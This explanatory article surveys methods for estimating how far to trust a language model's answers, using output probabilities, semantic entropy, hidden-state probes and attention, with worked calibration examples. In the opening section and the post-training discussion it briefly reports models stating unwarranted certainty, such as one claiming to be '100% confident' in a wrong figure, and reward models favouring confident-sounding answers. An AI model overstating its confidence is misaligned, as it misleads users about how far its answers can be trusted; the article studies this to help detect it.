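# Estimating language model uncertainty from hidden states and token attributions

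## What does it mean to read a model's confidence from the inside?

Uncertainty estimation for large language models means trying to give each answer a number that shows how far a reader should trust it. This is needed because a language model produces text by predicting what comes next, and its false answers can sound as fluent and assured as its true ones. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave the wrong figure for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica, then replied to a follow-up question that it was "100% confident". Researchers use the word "hallucination" both for fluent false statements and for statements that the text supplied to the model does not support.

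With a reliable confidence estimate, a program could withhold doubtful answers, look up a source or pass the question to a person. Some methods compute this estimate from the model's output alone. Others use intermediate values that the model computes while producing its output. One group of these methods uses the model's hidden states, and another measures token attributions, meaning how much each token contributed to the answer.

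### One question through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the question "What is the capital of Australia?", the model looks up a starting vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model often used in this research, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

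A layer changes a hidden state by adding to it. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, write the change as a running sum, where h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update brings in information from elsewhere in the text. Each layer has several attention heads, and for every token each head computes attention weights over that token and all earlier ones. The weights are positive and sum to 1. At the end of the question, one head might put most of its weight on "capital" and "Australia" and add a mixture of information from those words. The feed-forward update then transforms each token's vector separately. The hidden state at any layer is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added, and a researcher can read it at that point.

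After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by a matrix to get one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into output probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the vocabulary held only "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne", with logits of 6, 5 and 2. The probabilities would be 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, here "Canberra", while random sampling would give "Sydney" about one time in four. The model appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

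### Uncertainty and confidence

The example involves both uncertainty, which is how widely the probabilities spread over the possible answers, and confidence, which is how likely one particular answer is to be right. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) write uncertainty as U(x), a property of the question x, and confidence as C(x, s), a property of the question together with an answer s. Much of the field uses the words interchangeably, as Shorinwa and colleagues do for simplicity, and this is often harmless. But uncertainty doesn't always predict whether an answer is right. If a model is asked to name any city in Australia, its probabilities may spread over a dozen names, all of them correct. If it is asked for the capital, it may wrongly put 0.99 on "Sydney".

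Uncertainty in this sense has no ground truth, because nobody can look up how undecided a model really was about a question. Liang and colleagues conclude that researchers have to test an uncertainty score against something they can check, and 146 of the 159 papers in their survey use whether the answer was correct. An accurate measure of indecision can fail this test because the model is confident in a wrong answer.

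The test also depends on the correctness labels, which a person, a matching rule or another model assigns to the answers. A rule that requires an exact string match will mark "10 cents" wrong when the reference answer is "$0.10". Liang and colleagues note that papers often don't state their rule and then compare results obtained under different rules.

### Judging a score

The standard measures are easiest to see on a small case. Here are ten invented answers, sorted by confidence:

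| Answer | Confidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right |
| 2 | 0.90 | right |
| 3 | 0.85 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.80 | right |
| 5 | 0.75 | right |
| 6 | 0.60 | right |
| 7 | 0.55 | wrong |
| 8 | 0.40 | right |
| 9 | 0.30 | wrong |
| 10 | 0.20 | wrong |

The most common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 right-wrong pairs. Answers 1 and 2 each rank above all four wrong answers, answers 4, 5 and 6 each rank above three, and answer 8 ranks above two. The right answer ranks higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.79.

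In use, somebody has to pick a cut-off. Selective prediction means answering only when confidence passes a threshold and abstaining otherwise. Without a threshold, the model in the table is wrong 40% of the time. A threshold of 0.5 leaves seven answers, two of them wrong, for an error rate of 29%. Raising it to 0.7 leaves five answers with one wrong, or 20%, at the price of silence on half the questions. (Choosing a threshold that guarantees some error rate on new questions takes labelled data and a further statistical step.)

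The risk-coverage curve plots this trade-off for every possible threshold, with the share of questions answered on one axis and the error rate among those answers on the other. A lower curve is better. The error rate averages 0.22 over the ten possible thresholds in the table. It would average 0.40 for a random ordering and 0.11 for an ideal one, which ranks all six right answers first. Some papers report the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how far a method moves from the random average towards the ideal one and is 0.62 here. Other papers report the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of flagged answers that are wrong against the share of all wrong answers that are flagged. Its chance level is the error rate, so its values are hard to interpret unless that rate is also reported.

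All of these depend only on the order of the scores. Halving every confidence in the table leaves the AUROC at 0.79, even though answers that are nearly always right would now have confidence below 50%. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures it by sorting the answers into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. With two bins split at 0.5, the upper seven answers have average confidence 0.77 and accuracy 0.71, and the lower three have 0.30 and 0.33, which gives an ECE of 0.05. Halving the confidences raises it to 0.285. However, ECE doesn't measure whether correct answers score higher than incorrect ones. A score of 0.6 for every answer would have an ECE of zero here and an AUROC of 0.5.

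The Brier score is sensitive to both faults. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0, and lower is better. The confidences in the table score 0.179, while a constant confidence of 0.6 scores 0.24. Answer 3, the confident mistake, accounts for two-fifths of the 0.179. Among the 146 papers that test against correctness, Liang and colleagues count 81 that report only ranking measures. More than half of these papers therefore give no evidence that a score of 0.8 means four in five answers are right.

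### What the outputs can show, and where they fail

The cheapest estimate of confidence is the probability that the model gave to its own answer. For an answer of several tokens it is a product:

p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Longer answers get lower probabilities even when they are no less likely to be correct, so researchers usually normalise for length. A harder problem is that the model splits probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris".

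Post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, can also make its probabilities less reliable. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that base models, which have only been trained to predict text, were well calibrated over the meanings of their answers, even the small ones. After post-training, the models were often overconfident.

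*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that calibration worsened more with preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse answers) than with imitation of example answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes the same decline and suggests that one likely cause is that the reward models used in post-training tend to favour confident-sounding responses, whether or not they are correct.

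The final probability is even less informative when the model writes out its reasoning first, because the last token then only repeats a conclusion the reasoning has already fixed. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that after reasoning to a label, a model gives that label a probability close to 1, whether or not it is correct. Replacing that reasoning with reasoning for the opposite label flipped the answer, and the new answer's probability was also close to 1.

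Token entropy uses the whole probability distribution instead of only the chosen token's probability. It is −Σ p log₂ p over the vocabulary, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads. In the Canberra example, it is 0.93 bits. Small models can give wrong and inconsistent answers even when token entropy is near zero. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports a multiple-choice question on which a Qwen model with half a billion parameters gave the wrong answer, "D", with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five sampled answers to the same question were D, A, B, D and C.

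Semantic entropy is the best known of the sampling-based methods, which use that kind of disagreement. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample ten answers to a question and group those that mean the same. Two answers go in the same group if a language model classifies each as implying the other. The entropy is then computed over the groups, so the three ways of saying "Paris" count once. For the five Qwen answers, whose groups have shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, it is 1.92 bits. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models from 2023, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy without the grouping and 0.687 for a simple classifier on hidden states. The grouping can make mistakes. In one case it separated "1 October 1998" from "1998" and raised a false alarm over a correct date.

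Farquhar and colleagues say plainly that their method targets arbitrary errors, which change from sample to sample, and does not help when a model is consistently wrong. Later work suggests that this exception is large. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew fifteen samples per question and separated the errors that the model repeated every time from those that varied. These are their AUROC values for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

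| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier on hidden states, same dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 |

On repeated errors, semantic entropy does slightly worse than chance. The hidden-state classifier also does worse than before but remains useful, which is probably the best argument for looking inside the model. However, it used labelled examples from the same dataset, and the other three methods did not. Tan and colleagues also found that larger models make far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so repeated errors make up a larger share of the total. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers are wrong. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions,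 *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports scores of 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for classifiers on internal values. Reasoning seems to make the problem worse, since *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) finds that it makes a model's mistakes more consistent from one sample to the next.

Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask the model for it. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had eleven models state their confidence across several question sets. Stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of the answers were correct. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. On the hardest version of a task about predicting a person's age at death, the models stated 34% confidence when the true chance of being right was under 10%, while on easy tests they tended to be underconfident.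 Reasoning models were much better calibrated on the age-at-death task, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 against 0.150 for ordinary chat models. By contrast, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. The entropy of their output probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones considerably better than their stated confidence does.

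### Who can look inside

Reading hidden states or attention weights requires white-box access, which includes a model's internal values as well as its text. Black-box access includes only the text. Some authors, including Liang and colleagues, add a gray-box level for services that return only text and token probabilities.

Anyone with suitable hardware has white-box access to an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen, because its developer publishes the trained parameters. A closed model's developer also has white-box access to it, but customers usually do not. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) identifies no closed model that comes with its internal states. Even gray-box access has been shrinking. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew token probabilities from its reasoning models, Google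 disabled them on Gemini 3, and Anthropic never offered them. None of the 13 methods in that benchmark that need probabilities, hidden states or attention could run on the three leading closed models.

Users of closed models can use a second model to estimate whether an answer is correct. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, trained an external estimator on the answers of seven models. It takes only text as input, and it predicted the correctness of new answers from those models with an AUROC of 0.862. A second model's hidden states can also be used. Tan and colleagues fed answers from Qwen2.5 7B to Llama 3.1 70B and trained a classifier on the larger model's hidden states. On repeated errors it reached 0.874, compared with 0.825 for a classifier on Qwen's own hidden states. This is probably because models seldom share their consistent mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5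 14B repeated an error every time, the Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Since the second model needs only the text of the answer, this method should in principle work for closed models too, though it would measure one model's assessment of another.

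## How does a probe turn a hidden state into a confidence score?

Tan and colleagues compared semantic entropy with hidden-state classifiers, which are a type of probe. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal values while the model's own parameters stay frozen. A developer trains the probe on answers already known to be right or wrong, then applies it to new answers. The usual procedure has six steps.

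1. Collect questions with known answers. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, used about 1,000 from each of seven datasets.
2. Have the model answer every question, usually with greedy decoding.
3. Give each answer a correctness label, 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
4. For each answer, save the hidden state at one chosen layer and token, such as the last token of the answer.
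5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the labels from the saved vectors, keeping some answers aside for testing.
6. For a new answer, take the hidden state at the same layer and token and read off the probability.

### The formula, worked by hand

Logistic regression multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

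confidence = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state after standardisation, which subtracts each number's average over the training answers and divides by its standard deviation. The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers per hidden state, so the probe has 4,097 parameters.

Fitting means finding the w and b that make the average cross-entropy loss as small as possible. For an answer with label y and confidence p, the loss is

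−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

A confidence of 0.8 costs 0.22 if the answer is right and 1.61 if it is wrong. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the training set held these four answers, already standardised:

| Answer | First number | Second number | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | −0.2 | right |
| B | −0.2 | 1.4 | right |
| C | 0.2 | −1.4 | wrong |
| D | −1.4 | 0.2 | wrong |

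Adding the two numbers separates the right answers from the wrong ones, since the sum is 1.2 for both right answers and −1.2 for both wrong ones. Neither number is enough alone, because C (wrong) is higher than B (right) on the first, and D (wrong) is higher than A (right) on the second.

Training starts with both weights and b at zero, so every answer has confidence 0.5 and the average loss is 0.69. The slope of the loss for each weight is the average, over the four answers, of (p − y) times the number that weight multiplies. For the first weight this is (−0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.7) / 4 = −0.3. The second weight has the same slope, and the slope for b is zero. Subtracting each slope, with a step size of 1, makes both weights 0.3 and leaves b at zero. The right answers then have confidence 0.59 and the wrong ones 0.41, and the average loss falls to 0.53.

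More steps would keep raising the weights, because a straight line separates these four answers perfectly and the loss keeps falling as the confidences approach 0 and 1. Most software therefore adds a penalty on large weights. With the default penalty in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, both weights settle near 0.7. A new answer with the hidden state (1.5, 0.5) then has a weighted sum of 1.4 and a confidence of 0.80.

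An even simpler version needs no fitting. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the average hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the right ones and measures how far each new hidden state lies along the resulting direction. In the example, the averages are (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, −0.6), so the direction is the same as before, and the new answer scores 1.41. This score can rank answers, which is enough for AUROC, but it is not a probability.

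### Two early versions

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. They called the prediction P(IK), for "I know", and added a small output, the value head, to compute it from the hidden state of the question's last token. To create labels, they sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the question went into the training set 20 times as known and 10 times as not known, which pushed the prediction towards two-thirds. On new trivia questions, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 with good calibration. The value head was not strictly a probe, because training also changed the rest of the model, so the hidden states could adapt to the task.

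P(IK) depended on the text before the question as well as the question itself. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

It is less clear how much P(IK) reflected the model's own knowledge rather than the general difficulty of the question. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of equal size but different training data. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.46 on questions that only it answered correctly and 0.41 on questions that only the second answered correctly. The second model also gave higher scores to the questions that only it answered correctly, by a similar margin. So some of the signal was specific to each model, but the gaps were small.

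In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) kept the model frozen and looked for a difference between true and false statements. They assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, mostly from tables of facts. For example, the entry for hydrogen gave the true statement that its atomic number is 1, and a value from another row gave the false statement that it is 34. After the model read each statement, a small neural network with three hidden layers used the final hidden state to classify the statement as true or false. The researchers trained this network on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

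At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b, a Meta model from 2022, and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Guessing would give about 50%. The same network reached only 54% on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, so superficial features of the wording probably don't explain the result. For Llama 2, accuracy varied by topic, from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities.

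Nearly all of these statements came from the researchers, not the model. On 245 statements that OPT-6.7b had generated, the network was 56% to 64% accurate, depending on the layer. It rated too many of them as true, so the researchers used 30% of the statements to choose a higher threshold, which raised the best accuracy on the rest to 71%.

### Before or after the answer

A probe can use the hidden state at the end of the question, as in P(IK), or after the model has answered. Scoring the question first lets a program look up a source or pass the question on before generating an answer. However, this gives only one score per question, so if the model samples "Canberra" on one run and "Sydney" on the next, both answers get the same confidence.

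Waiting until the sentence is finished also lets the probe catch mistakes that arise during generation. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a sentence beginning "Pluto is the smallest". Each word is plausible, but few true endings remain, and GPT-4 completed the sentence with a false one. The model may have had the information to recognise the finished sentence as false, yet been unable to avoid it while generating one token at a time.

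Probes applied early, before generation or at the first output token, still predict correctness fairly well. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting from the last prompt token whether a model's code will pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so the probe may rely partly on simple features like this. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, used the first output token and predicted correctness with about 75% accuracy across six models. The improvement over always guessing the more common label varied by model. On trivia questions, their hidden-state classifier was right 78.5% of the time for Gemma 2 9B, compared with 73.5% for that baseline. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 78.2% and 56.7%.

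Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the hidden-state probe with classifiers trained only on the text of the question. On the trivia dataset used for training, the best of these classifiers slightly outperformed the probe, but the probe did better on other factual datasets. An early probe that works well on data like its training data may therefore be detecting which questions are hard, which a developer could do without access to the model's internal values.

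The same problem can persist after the model starts to reason. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models that pass each token through the same layers several times. Among answers that had not stated a conclusion after 48 tokens, a probe predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, but surface features did about as well across different questions. The hidden states did contain some information that distinguished two answers to the same question, which is better evidence that they reflect the particular attempt.

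### Which layer

The best layer to probe is usually past the middle of the model. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes to detect true statements at every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models, using 100,000 labels. The best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the model, and error rose again after it. Using that layer instead of the last one lowered the error by 0.084 in the smallest model but only 0.018 in the largest. Probes on the first layer performed close to chance. A plausible explanation, which Azaria and Mitchell also suggest, is that early layers mostly process low-level features of the text, while the last layer mainly works to produce the next token.

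The best layer to probe can change with the text, even in the same model. For OPT-6.7b, it was layer 20 of 32 on the researchers' statements and layer 28 on the model's own statements. The standard solution is to train a separate probe on each layer and choose the best one on a development set, as *LUMOS* (2026) does. Choosing on the test set would overstate the result, because the highest of 32 scores is partly due to luck.

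A probe can also use every layer and learn how much weight to give each. *ProbPlug* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for yes-or-no classification with Qwen3 8B. Expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.081 over five datasets, compared with 0.098 for a probe in the style of Azaria and Mitchell. For confident predictions, the weight fell mostly on the first six and last six of the 36 layers. This may not contradict the results above, because the weights show which layers the network used in combination, and a middle layer could still be the best one to use alone.

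### Which token

Many studies probe the hidden state at the last token of the answer, since attention lets that token draw on everything before it. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that probes work better on what they call the exact answer tokens, meaning those that would change whether the response is correct if they were changed. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", these are the tokens of "Hartford".

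They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets, without limiting the length of the answers. They trained a logistic regression for each token position and chose the layer using validation data. The table gives AUROC for the two instruction-tuned models on trivia questions, Winobias (a test of whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns) and arithmetic problems. The last row uses the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens instead of a probe.

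| Signal | Mistral: trivia | Mistral: Winobias | Mistral: maths | Llama: trivia | Llama: Winobias | Llama: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last generated token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Lowest logit in exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

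The exact answer token gave the best result in every column, with gains over the last token ranging from 0.02 to 0.18. Across a whole response, the signal was strong just after the question, weakened as the model wrote, peaked at the exact answer, then dropped and partly recovered towards the end.

Finding the exact answer in a response is difficult. On open-ended questions, Orgad and colleagues searched the response for the reference answer and, if that failed, had Mistral 7B extract the answer. This procedure located right and wrong answers in different ways, which could in principle have made them easier to tell apart. A deployed system also has no reference answer to search for. But on 1,000 trivia questions, each model could extract answers from its own responses 95% to 99% of the time, so the method doesn't depend on having the reference.

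*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a substitute that takes less computation, the last token of the first generated sentence, because models often state their answer in that sentence. The choice of token matters less for some purposes. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) found the same trends with the final token, the token before the exact answer and the last token of the exact answer. If the prompt tells the model to output only its answer, the last token and the exact answer token are nearly the same.

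### Do more elaborate probes work better?

Many newer methods replace the raw hidden state with a more elaborate summary of the model's computation. Their papers often change the prompts, labels and classifier as well, so it is hard to tell what produced an improvement. Srey and colleagues kept those things fixed and compared 19 kinds of input to the same linear probe. They used five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Three of the seven datasets had short factual answers, two had yes-or-no questions and two were multiple choice. These are in-domain averages over all models and datasets for nine of the 19 inputs:

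| Input to the linear probe | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states averaged over all answer tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.227 |
| Lookback ratio (attention to the input relative to the answer so far) | 0.824 | 0.208 |
| Last token's hidden state at the last layer | 0.819 | 0.216 |
| Attention to the two preceding answer tokens | 0.812 | 0.216 |
| Hidden states from all layers, joined end to end | 0.809 | 0.268 |
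| Ten highest output probabilities | 0.753 | 0.185 |
| Internal variance (disagreement between layers, plus token entropy) | 0.756 | 0.154 |
| Distance from the hidden states of correct training answers | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| Token entropy alone | 0.583 | 0.326 |

The scores of the top few inputs are too close for their order to mean much, but they are clearly higher than those of the more processed features. Joining the hidden states of all layers gave the probe far more numbers than averaging them did, but scored slightly worse. None of the top inputs was well calibrated. Internal variance was better calibrated, despite its lower AUROC. The ranking changes considerably when the test data differ from the training data.

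Srey and colleagues conclude that a linear classifier can already access most of the information about correctness. A summary such as token entropy reduces thousands of internal values to one number, and the probe can't recover the discarded information. When given the raw hidden state, the probe can learn which values to use from the training labels.

The same reasoning suggests why larger probes add little. On Qwen3 8B, the researchers replaced the linear probe with a network with one hidden layer and then with a convolutional network, which applies small filters along the list of inputs. Both improved results on weak inputs such as internal variance, but gains on hidden states and attention were limited. The researchers trained each probe on fewer than 1,000 answers, though a few hundred were enough for most of the performance. With 4,096 weights, a linear probe can nearly always separate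 that many answers perfectly, even with shuffled labels. It already has plenty of flexibility, which is probably one reason for the poor calibration as well.

An earlier result appears to conflict with this. In *InternalInspector I2*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2024) fed the hidden states, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs of every layer of Llama 2 7B into a convolutional network. The network predicted with 75% accuracy whether trivia answers were correct, compared with 60% for Azaria and Mitchell's method. But most of the gain depended on a contrastive loss, an extra training objective that pulls the network's internal vectors for correct answers together and away from those for incorrect ones. Without it, accuracy was 63%. Srey and colleagues didn't test this objective, so the way a probe is trained may matter more than its size.

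The prompt also affects the probe because it changes the hidden states that the probe receives. Srey and colleagues compared three instructions on two multiple-choice datasets: give only the final answer, write one sentence of reasoning first, or think step by step. Reasoning often made right and wrong answers harder for a probe to separate, even though it didn't make the answers less accurate. Separation was generally worst with one sentence of reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning recovered some of the loss and occasionally matched or beat direct answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems where reasoning helps much more, step-by-step reasoning made Gemma 3 12B's answers more accurate and easier to separate.

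The researchers suspect that a single sentence of reasoning adds formulaic words with little information about correctness. They also suspect that longer reasoning adds useful content, but that averaging a feature over every token dilutes it. Their follow-up tests only partly supported this. Averaging over the answer tokens alone improved some hidden-state features but made several probability-based features much worse. They recommend training probes on direct answers by default. The researchers elicited all of the reasoning through prompt instructions and switched off the models' built-in thinking mode, so the study did not cover the much longer traces that reasoning models produce.

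## How is confidence tracked through long answers and chains of reasoning?

A single confidence score suits a short answer, but a biography or a medical explanation may contain dozens of claims, most true and a few false. If each of twenty claims independently has a 95% chance of being true, the whole answer has only a 36% chance of being free of errors. A rule that marks an answer wrong for any false claim would therefore reject most such answers. A detector trained on those labels also couldn't identify which sentence a reader should check.

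### Labelling claims, entities and steps

One solution is to label each claim separately. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to split long answers into atomic claims, each stating a single fact, and to mark each claim as supported, unsupported or unknown. Having GPT-4o reason in writing before giving a one-word verdict worked much better than asking for the verdict directly. Labelling one model's answers to 3,300 requests for biographies cost about $100.

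Extracting a claim usually means rewording it, so it may no longer line up with the model's original tokens. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead labelled entities such as names, dates and citations, because each occupies a definite run of tokens. Claude 4 Sonnet found the entities and checked them with web searches. A person who independently labelled 50 of them agreed with Claude on 84%. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Mistakes in the labels limit how well a detector can learn and how accurately researchers can measure its performance.

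Entity labels can also miss errors about how real entities are related. For example, "Canberra is the largest city in Australia" is false, even though both places exist. Claude sometimes handled such cases by marking a longer phrase.

Reasoning steps are easier to label when a program can check them. A simple parser can confirm that "15 + 7 = 22" is correct, while steps in word problems usually need a person or another model to judge them.

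### Flagging entities as the model writes

Obeso and colleagues applied the logistic regression formula from the basic probe to every token, using a layer near the end of the model (layer 30 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B). This gives the probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

An error may affect only part of an entity, as in "born in 2002", where only the final digits might be wrong. The loss function therefore starts by scoring every token separately, then gradually shifts to the highest-scoring token in each entity. By the end of training, the loss is low for a false entity if at least one token scores high, and for a true entity only if all its tokens score low.

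A second version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to the model's layers. The adapters can improve detection, but they also change the text that the model writes, unless training penalises such changes. These are AUROC values for Llama 3.3 70B on two sets of long answers (LongFact and the medical HealthBench), short trivia answers and maths problems:

| Method | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
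|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes' advantage was most consistent on long answers. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy slightly outperformed the linear probe on trivia, and semantic entropy did so on maths. On long text, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long text, however many short examples they had.

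These probes still miss many errors. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of true entities, the LoRA version for the 70B model caught 72% of the false ones on LongFact. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model and having it abstain as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the unmonitored model attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Meaningfully reducing the errors meant losing about half of the correct answers, and they conclude that the method isn't reliable enough for production.

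The LoRA probes also worked on text from other models. When a probe's model processed another model's answers, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own answers. The model had not written this text, so the probe could not have been measuring its indecision while writing. The probe may instead detect a mismatch between the text and the information stored in the model, or features that invented details share.

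### Scoring a claim from attention

Shelmanov and colleagues scored claims with an "uncertainty head", a transformer of about 10 million parameters that runs alongside the frozen language model. For each token, the head receives the logarithms of the highest output probabilities and the attention weights from that token to a few tokens just before it. Mistral 7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so using two preceding tokens gives 2,048 attention weights per token.

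The uncertainty head marks the tokens of the claim being scored and processes the whole answer, so other parts of the answer can influence the claim's score. It then averages its outputs over the marked tokens and converts the average into the probability that the claim is a hallucination.

The uncertainty head had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.66 on biographies written by Mistral 7B, where chance was 0.29. Azaria and Mitchell's network reached 0.54, and claim-conditioned probability, the best method that used only output probabilities, reached 0.50. An uncertainty head trained only on biographies also did best on six of seven other topics.

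Hidden states were less useful than attention here. On validation data, the uncertainty head scored 0.642 with attention and output probabilities but only 0.582 with hidden states alone. Adding hidden states to attention and output probabilities lowered the score to 0.589. Versions that used hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while those that used attention sometimes had not overfit after ten.

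This differs from the linear-probe comparison in *From Signals to Transfer*, where hidden states did about as well as attention. One plausible reason is that hidden states contain a lot of information about the topic, which a network with millions of parameters can memorise.

### Measuring distance from good answers

A detector can examine every token and give one score for the whole answer. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, measure how far each token's hidden state lies from the hidden states of tokens in good answers.

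1. Have the model answer the training questions and keep the good answers. For datasets with short or easily checked answers, the researchers required an exact match. For the others, they required more than 0.3 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency.
2. At each layer, collect the hidden states of all tokens in the kept answers and compute their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
3. For every token in another answer, compute the distance from the mean at each layer.
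4. Average the distances over the tokens, which leaves one number per layer.
5. Compress these numbers into ten with principal component analysis, add the probability of the answer, and fit a linear regression that predicts the answer's quality.

The researchers used one part of the training data for the mean and covariance and another for the regression, then recomputed the mean and covariance on all of it. The distance of a hidden state h is

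d(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

This is the square of what statisticians usually call the Mahalanobis distance. The covariance matrix records how much each number in the hidden state varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The point (1, 1) would be at distance 1.1 and the point (1, −1) at distance 10. Both are equally far from the mean in a straight line, but the second is less typical because the two numbers tend to rise and fall together.

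The same example shows why it matters to measure distances before averaging. The points (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both have a distance of 10, but their average, (0, 0), has a distance of zero. Earlier methods averaged the hidden states first. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, those methods usually ranked answers about as well as chance, or worse.

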